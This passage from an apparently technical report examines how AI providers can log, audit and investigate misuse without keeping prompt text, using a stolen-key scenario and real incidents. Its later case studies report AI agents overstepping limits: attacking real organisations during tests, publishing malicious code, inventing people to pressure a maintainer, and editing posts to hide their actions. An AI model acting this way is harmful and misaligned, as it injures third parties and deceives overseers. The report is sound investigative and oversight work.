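The customer should also look for entries in the provider's log that don't match any of its own requests. The provider might have invented them, but it is more likely that someone stole a key and used it to contact the provider directly, which leaves no trace in the customer's records. The thief also gets the receipts for these requests, so the customer wouldn't notice if the provider left the requests out of the log. Billing records could reveal the omission if the provider charged for the requests.

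Customers who want their requests kept out of the log, like a criminal gang, won't report missing entries. To find them, an auditor would have to compare the log with billing data or with the records of a company that carries the traffic, such as Cloudflare. If someone at the provider controlled both the log and the billing system, only the outside company's records would be independent.

Even a complete log can contain false labels. A commitment proves what the text was, but not that the classifier ran on that text or produced the logged score. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the logging software in a trusted execution environment, so that outsiders can check which program wrote the entries. They haven't built this, and recent attacks have forged the attestations it would rely on.

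### Logs of who read the text

When a provider does keep text, customers may want a reliable record of which staff have read it. Reviewers at Anthropic can't alter the log of their own access, but customers may also worry that the people who run the log could alter it.

Eligible customers can receive some of these records. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a feed that logs an event each time an employee views a customer's prompts or responses. Each event includes the time, the message's identifier, the employee's department and a reason, such as a safety review, but not the employee's name. Events can take up to two business days to arrive. Google Cloud offers a similar log, which can include the employee's location and the number of the support case that led to the access.

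Anthropic's feed leaves out the company's chat products and models that customers use through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. It also doesn't record when software reads the text. An empty feed therefore means that no employee has viewed the covered text, but classifiers may have processed all of it.

The feed does have an event for when Anthropic preserves text beyond the normal period. If the customer manages its own encryption key, Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved text under a different key, so the customer can no longer block access to it by withdrawing its own. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Access Transparency* stated that preservation always followed a human review. The current version says automated systems can also start preservation.

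Anthropic has since added a signed, append-only log of these events, now in beta. Each customer has its own log and can check proofs that an event is in it and that nobody has rewritten earlier entries. These proofs cover only part of what a customer or regulator would want to know.

| What to check | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed an event | Proofs, and the log's public key from an independent source |
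| Everyone sees the same log | A top hash that the provider has published or an outside witness has signed |
| Every viewing produced an event | A second record of access, or an audit of every way to reach the text |
| The stated reason was true | Evidence about the investigation itself |

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often assume they have verified a log after doing only some of the necessary checks. A separate log for each customer makes it easier to forget the second check in the table, because nobody else normally sees that customer's top hash. Customers should ask who outside Anthropic receives it.

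The third check is the hardest. Anthropic says its internal tools for reaching the covered text create an event for each viewing, but an engineer who found another route to the text might not trigger one. A customer that manages its own key also has its cloud company's record of each time Anthropic asked to use the key. That record may miss some viewings, because Anthropic stores the key temporarily and may use it for several viewings without asking again. An auditor could test the feed by having an employee open particular messages and checking that the events arrive, but this would test only the routes the auditor knew about.

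Customers who store the text themselves are in a better position. Help Net Security notes that under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer's own audit logging can cover the stored text. The cloud company can then record each time Anthropic's monitor reads from the store, in a log that Anthropic doesn't control. The customer still wouldn't see what the monitor does with the text after reading it.

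## Investigating an incident without the provider's copy of the content

Suppose a thief steals an access key from a hospital and uses it to send the hypothetical provider 40,000 requests over three nights. The hospital normally sends about 2,000 a day and notices only when its monthly bill arrives, 28 days after the first night. The provider has a tamper-evident log but, under zero data retention (ZDR), none of the text of the prompts or responses.

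The investigation has eight steps: stop deletion, build a timeline, find linked accounts, ask the customer for its copy of the text, check that copy against the log, establish the cause, look for similar cases, and report. The provider can do the first three without the text.

### Stopping deletion and building a timeline

The provider should revoke the key and then stop every deletion that could affect the case, because several useful records are about to expire. Under the scheme recommended earlier, it keeps full network addresses for 30 days, so it will delete the first night's addresses in two days. It may also be about to destroy the month's key for prompt hashes, and without that key nobody could check whether a suspected prompt matches a stored hash. The provider's freeze should cover only the hospital's account and any accounts later linked to it, since there is no reason to break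 its deletion promises to the other 4,999 customers. The hospital has to freeze its own records too.

The metadata shows roughly what happened. The hospital's software sends requests from one server, mostly in working hours. The thief's requests came from an unfamiliar address between midnight and 6 a.m., at about 37 a minute, so a script must have sent them. If they were of average length, they total 80 million tokens. The hospital can compare the times with its staff's access records and subtract its own overnight requests.

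For some questions, searching a well-designed log works better than searching raw text. Bindschaedler and colleagues gave each event in Agent Flight Recorder eight fields, including the action the model proposed, what a policy filter decided, who approved the action and which agent had asked for it. When they searched these fields for filter decisions, every result was relevant, compared with 1.3% of results from an ordinary text search. When the text search was used to find tasks that one agent had passed to another, 7.7% of its results were relevant. The test used artificial events. Some of the fields, such as the exact command and its result, are also raw content that a provider under ZDR would have to leave out.

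Next, the provider looks for other accounts that used the thief's address or sent prompts with the same keyed hash. Payment details don't help, because the hospital pays the bill. A shared address is weak evidence by itself, since thousands of people may use the same VPN, a service that hides its users' addresses. But if a second clinic's account also jumped to 37 requests a minute on the same nights, the thief probably has that clinic's key as well.

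### Asking the customer for its text

The hospital may keep all its own conversations and still not have the thief's. If the hospital's own software saves the conversations, it will have saved nothing from those nights, because the thief contacted the provider directly. The thief's requests will be in the hospital's storage if the provider's service writes every conversation there. Customer-held systems meant to catch stolen keys presumably have to work this way, and a customer should confirm that before relying on one.

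The customer also has to agree to share the text. OpenAI leaves that choice to its customers. A hospital's lawyers may prefer to share as little as possible.

Reading a random sample of the requests is often enough. At one minute per request, one person would need 83 working days to read all 40,000, but only five hours to read 300. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that makes up 1% of the requests. The provider should choose the sample by request number, because a hospital embarrassed by the theft might pick the mildest requests.

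Software could read the rest without anyone at the provider seeing it. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a target of 1 January 2027 for a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If a similar system ran inside the hospital's cloud account, it could list the organisations the thief had targeted and leave everything else there.

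### Checking the text against the log

If the log contains a commitment to each request, the provider can check the hospital's text by recomputing the commitment from that text and the random value. Any altered word produces a mismatch. The theft also interferes with this check, because the thief received the random values along with the responses. The hospital could have a perfect copy of the text and be unable to prove that it is accurate. The provider should therefore deliver random values and receipts to a store that the customer registers in advance and that a stolen access key can't open.

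#### Message franking

Messaging companies have dealt with a similar problem. When someone reports an abusive message in an end-to-end encrypted app, the company has never seen the message and can't tell whether the person reporting it made it up. Facebook introduced a solution called message franking in 2016, for encrypted conversations in its Messenger app:

1. The sender's phone chooses a random value r and computes a commitment to the message m, C = H(r, m). It puts r inside the encrypted message and C outside, where Facebook can read it.
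2. Facebook computes a tag, R = H(K, C, sender, recipient, time), with a secret key K that only Facebook has. It delivers C and R along with the message.
3. The recipient's phone decrypts the message and checks that r and m produce C. If they don't, the phone rejects the message.
4. To report the message, the recipient sends Facebook m, r, R and the delivery details. Facebook recomputes C and then R, and if R matches, the message is genuine.

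Facebook doesn't have to store anything about individual messages. *Message Franking via Committing Authenticated Encryption* (Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart, 2017) defines the two guarantees such a system needs. A recipient must not be able to accuse someone of sending a message they didn't send, and a sender must not be able to send a message that the recipient can read but can't report. The paper also proves that a generalised version of Facebook's method provides both.

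The second guarantee did not hold for pictures. Facebook encrypted attachments with AES-GCM, a fast standard method that doesn't commit to its key (Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, *Fast Message Franking*, 2018). An attacker can therefore build one encrypted file that opens as a harmless picture with one key and as an abusive picture with another. The researchers sent such a file twice, with a different key each time. The recipient saw both pictures, but Facebook's reporting software treated the files as duplicates and included only the harmless one in the report. Facebook fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. The researchers also designed a more general repair, a fast form of encryption called encryptment, in which the encrypted file itself commits to its contents.

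A provider could repeat Facebook's mistake by logging a hash of the encrypted file instead of a hash of its readable contents. A dishonest customer could then prepare a file that decrypts differently under two keys, and later hand over the key that reveals innocent contents. This is hard with plain text, because the wrong key also produces visible gibberish, but an image or PDF attached to a prompt can hide it. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid the problem by having the auditor decrypt each event and check the readable contents against the logged hash.

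Most providers don't need franking, since their software reads each prompt in memory and can compute the commitment itself. Franking would help when prompts are sent encrypted into a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the logging software outside can't decrypt them. It would also let a provider store nothing for each request, but then the provider couldn't tell if a customer had left a request out. Since only the holder of K can check a tag, a court would have to trust the provider's answer unless the provider used digital signatures instead.

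#### Fingerprints of the model's computation

Commitments and tags don't help if nobody made them at the time, or if only the thief has the random values. Suppose the police find transcripts on the thief's laptop and want to know whether the provider's model wrote the attack scripts in them. The provider can run the model on the same text again, but the model's internal numbers may not match exactly, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and rounding then makes the totals differ slightly.

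*TOPLOC* (Ong and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that tolerates these differences. For every 32 tokens the model writes, the system takes the activations from the final layer and encodes the 128 largest values and their positions as a polynomial. The result is 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations of the 8-billion-parameter model in the paper. To check a response, someone with the model processes the finished text in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the largest values with those in the fingerprint.

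TOPLOC made no errors in tests that changed the model, the prompt or the precision of the arithmetic, but its true error rate may not be zero. After 1,000 trials without a mistake, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The tests also suit a buyer of computing power who worries that a supplier has swapped in a cheaper model. An investigator may worry more about one changed name in a long response, which would move the numbers much less but which a commitment would expose with certainty.

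The fingerprints are also large compared with the text. If a quarter of the average request's 2,000 tokens are output, each response needs 16 fingerprints, or about 4 kilobytes. That comes to 41 gigabytes a day, about half the size of the 80 gigabytes of text and nearly 14 times the size of the content-free log. The fingerprints also don't keep the text private, because anyone who has both them and the model can test guesses at the text, 32 tokens at a time.

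*DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a method that avoids most of the storage. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A checker with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same tokens, so the response serves as its own fingerprint. With 300 tokens of output, the method distinguished a model running at reduced 4-bit precision from the original with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A second version, which stores compressed activations, did equally well with only two tokens, and its fingerprints were 25% to 75% smaller than those of earlier methods.

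Logging an eight-byte seed for every request would add only 80 megabytes a day. If the provider chooses the seeds and keeps them secret, the seeds also tie each transcript to one log entry, because a customer who substituted an innocent conversation would need one that happened to fit the logged seed. This method doesn't work if the customer has turned randomness off, because every seed then gives the same response. Very short responses fit too many seeds to prove anything. The provider also has to keep a working copy of each old version of the model.

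In October 2026, Anthropic reported a similar prototype, built for its own security, that runs on production traffic and checks that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". It hasn't published error rates or storage costs.

### Cause, similar cases and the report

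The hospital can search its code and its employees' laptops to find out how the thief got the key. To find out why the classifier didn't stop the requests, the provider can rerun it on the hospital's text and see whether it failed or gave a warning that nobody acted on. Neither can do much to establish whether anyone was harmed. They can tell from a script for breaking into a clinic what the thief wanted, but they would need the clinic's own records to find out whether the script worked.

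To find similar cases, the provider can search its metadata for other keys that were suddenly used from a new address and ran requests all night. It has no old text to search, but it could send its other customers a description of the thief's prompts and ask them to search their own stored text, much as security companies share the signs of a known attack.

The first report is often due before the text arrives, so it should state the evidence for each finding to show readers which findings might change. For example, the provider might report that somebody used the key for 40,000 requests, according to its log, and that many of these were for ways into other clinics, according to 300 conversations that the hospital supplied and the provider checked. It might add that two of the five clinics named in those conversations have found no break-in and the other three haven't answered.

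### The stolen key under four arrangements

The last two columns assume that the provider keeps accounts, times, addresses, token counts and tool names, but no classifier scores or prompt hashes.

| Question | Provider keeps text for 30 days | Customer holds text | Metadata plus commitments | Metadata only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Key, address and any clues in the text | The same, if the hospital shares the text | Key and address | Key and address |
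| When? | To the minute | To the minute | To the minute, with proof that nobody altered the times later | To the minute, on the provider's word |
| How much? | 40,000 requests, 80 million tokens | The same | The same | The same |
| What did the thief ask? | Full text | Full text, if the hospital's store captured it | Unknown until somebody supplies text, which the provider can check | Unknown |
| What did the model produce? | Full text | Full text, on the same condition | Unknown until somebody supplies text, which the provider can check | Unknown; any text that turns up is hard to check |
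| Did harm follow? | The text names targets, who can check their systems | The same, through the hospital | Unknown unless a victim comes forward | Unknown unless a victim comes forward |
| Who else was affected? | Search every customer's text for the same targets | Each customer searches its own store | Other accounts that used the address | Other accounts that used the address |

Commitments help very little until somebody produces the text, but then they settle most disputes about whether it is real. Classifier labels would help more at the start. If 31,000 of the requests were labeled "cyber misuse", the provider would know on the first morning roughly what it was dealing with, but not whom to warn.

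The first column also depends on how quickly the incident is discovered. If the bill had arrived five days later, the provider would have deleted the text from all three nights, and it could have learned no more about the thief's questions and the model's answers than in the last column.

### When the customer is the culprit

Now suppose that nobody stole the key, and that the hospital is a front for a gang, which sent the 40,000 requests itself and deletes its copy when the provider asks for it. The second column of the table becomes almost the same as the last. With commitments, the provider can still prove that the requests happened, and the gang can't pass off recipes as the missing text. But nobody can recover the text of the requests. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that publishing hashes doesn't make the text available and that the parties have to arrange its storage separately.

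Deleting only the worst conversations would be a mistake for the gang. If it handed over the other 39,600 texts, the provider would know which 400 were missing, when the gang sent them and which tools the model called, and could reasonably start its investigation with those.

To prepare for this case, the provider can write a contract that requires customers to produce text for a serious investigation and lets it suspend those that don't. The contract can also require storage that blocks deletion for 30 days, which the large cloud companies sell, though the customer would then need an exception for patients who ask for erasure. If the dispute reaches an American court and the gang deleted the text to keep it out of the case, the judge can presume that the text was unfavourable to the gang.

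A victim may also have part of the evidence, such as a script left on a hacked server. To test the script against the log, the provider needs a separate commitment to each piece of code the model writes, as well as the random values. One commitment to the whole exchange would not work, because nobody can recompute it without the rest of the conversation. Even with separate commitments, the gang could defeat the test by changing one space in the script before running it.

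### Anthropic's espionage investigation

Published investigations suggest which findings require the content of prompts and responses, although most give little detail about the logs used. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code in an operation against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what its investigators found over the next ten days.

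The finding that attracted the most attention was that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Anthropic bases this on "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns". At its peak, the group sent several requests a second, far too fast for a person, and much more data went into the model than came out, which suggests that the model was analysing stolen files. Timestamps and token counts would be enough to show the request rate and the difference in data volume, but dividing the work into percentages also requires knowing what each request was for. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the figure.

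Other findings clearly needed content, such as the finding that the operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and that they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords, but they didn't work. Investigators could have learned this only by comparing Claude's claims with the results of its tool calls or with what victims told them. Anthropic doesn't say which comparison they made, or how it confirmed that "a handful" of the intrusions had succeeded.

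With metadata alone, Anthropic could probably have noticed the operation and banned the accounts, but it would have struggled to notify the victims because their names were in the prompts and responses.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of 141,006 runs had led to unauthorised access to three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed the access. Anthropic had kept complete records because the tests were its own, so the review shows what an investigation can achieve with the full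 text.

Network logs could have shown that the test machines were online when they shouldn't have been. Anthropic concedes that it and its testing partner should have reviewed those logs and the transcripts more thoroughly. But Anthropic drew its conclusions about the models from their written reasoning. In all four runs against one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated and published the package. An unreleased model realised that its target was real and stopped. Agent Flight Recorder deliberately leaves out a model's reasoning, so its log would show almost the same kind of attack in each case.

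The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic doesn't say whether it got the figure of 15 from Claude's transcript, the package registry or the server where Claude collected stolen data.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search overlooked a set of transcripts, and that in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software scanned these for public network and web addresses and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

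A provider could run the first of those scans on live traffic and keep only a yes or no for each conversation, but it would have needed to know in January what to scan for. Keeping text for 30 days wouldn't have helped much either, because the January incident was at least six months old when Anthropic found it, and the earliest of the other three dated from April.

Even with all this text, Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause in its training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

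### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

Staff detected another incident the same month through metadata. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. The agents had been acting against real people since 25 July, and the monitoring might have missed them for longer if one agent hadn't used Tor.

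The alert gave almost no information about what the agents had done. To find out, AISI's staff scanned and read the transcripts of all 122 runs, and they found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The public posts alone could have misled investigators, so AISI needed its own record of what the agent had written.

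AISI still couldn't tell whether the agent knew that its victims were real. To study this, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it repeatedly (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

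A replay like this requires the original instructions, the tools and enough of the transcript to recreate the moment when the model went wrong. A provider with only a risk score and a one-line summary couldn't attempt it, though a customer that held the text could. But the results also suggest that the text can mislead investigators. If a model's stated reasons are often invalid, an investigator who reads them may still be wrong about why it acted.

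### The Medicare portal and the Tumbler Ridge account

In two cases at OpenAI, what the company did with the evidence mattered more than finding it. In June 2026, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government wasn't told until September. It isn't publicly clear which records OpenAI used to work out what the agent had done, so we can't tell from this case whether a content-free log would have been enough. In general, a portal's own access log can show which records somebody opened, and only the agent's transcript can show what it was trying to do, but neither helps a victim who doesn't know to look.

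The other case involved a person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Employees discussed whether to tell the police, and the company decided the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat. It contacted the police after the attack.

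This was a consumer account, so OpenAI's staff had the text when they made that decision, but they disagreed about what it meant. With only a category and a severity level, they would have had even less basis for judging whether an attack was imminent.

The attacker had also opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI said it discovered this account only after the police released the attacker's name, which suggests the company found it through the registration details. OpenAI could have kept those details under any of the four arrangements.
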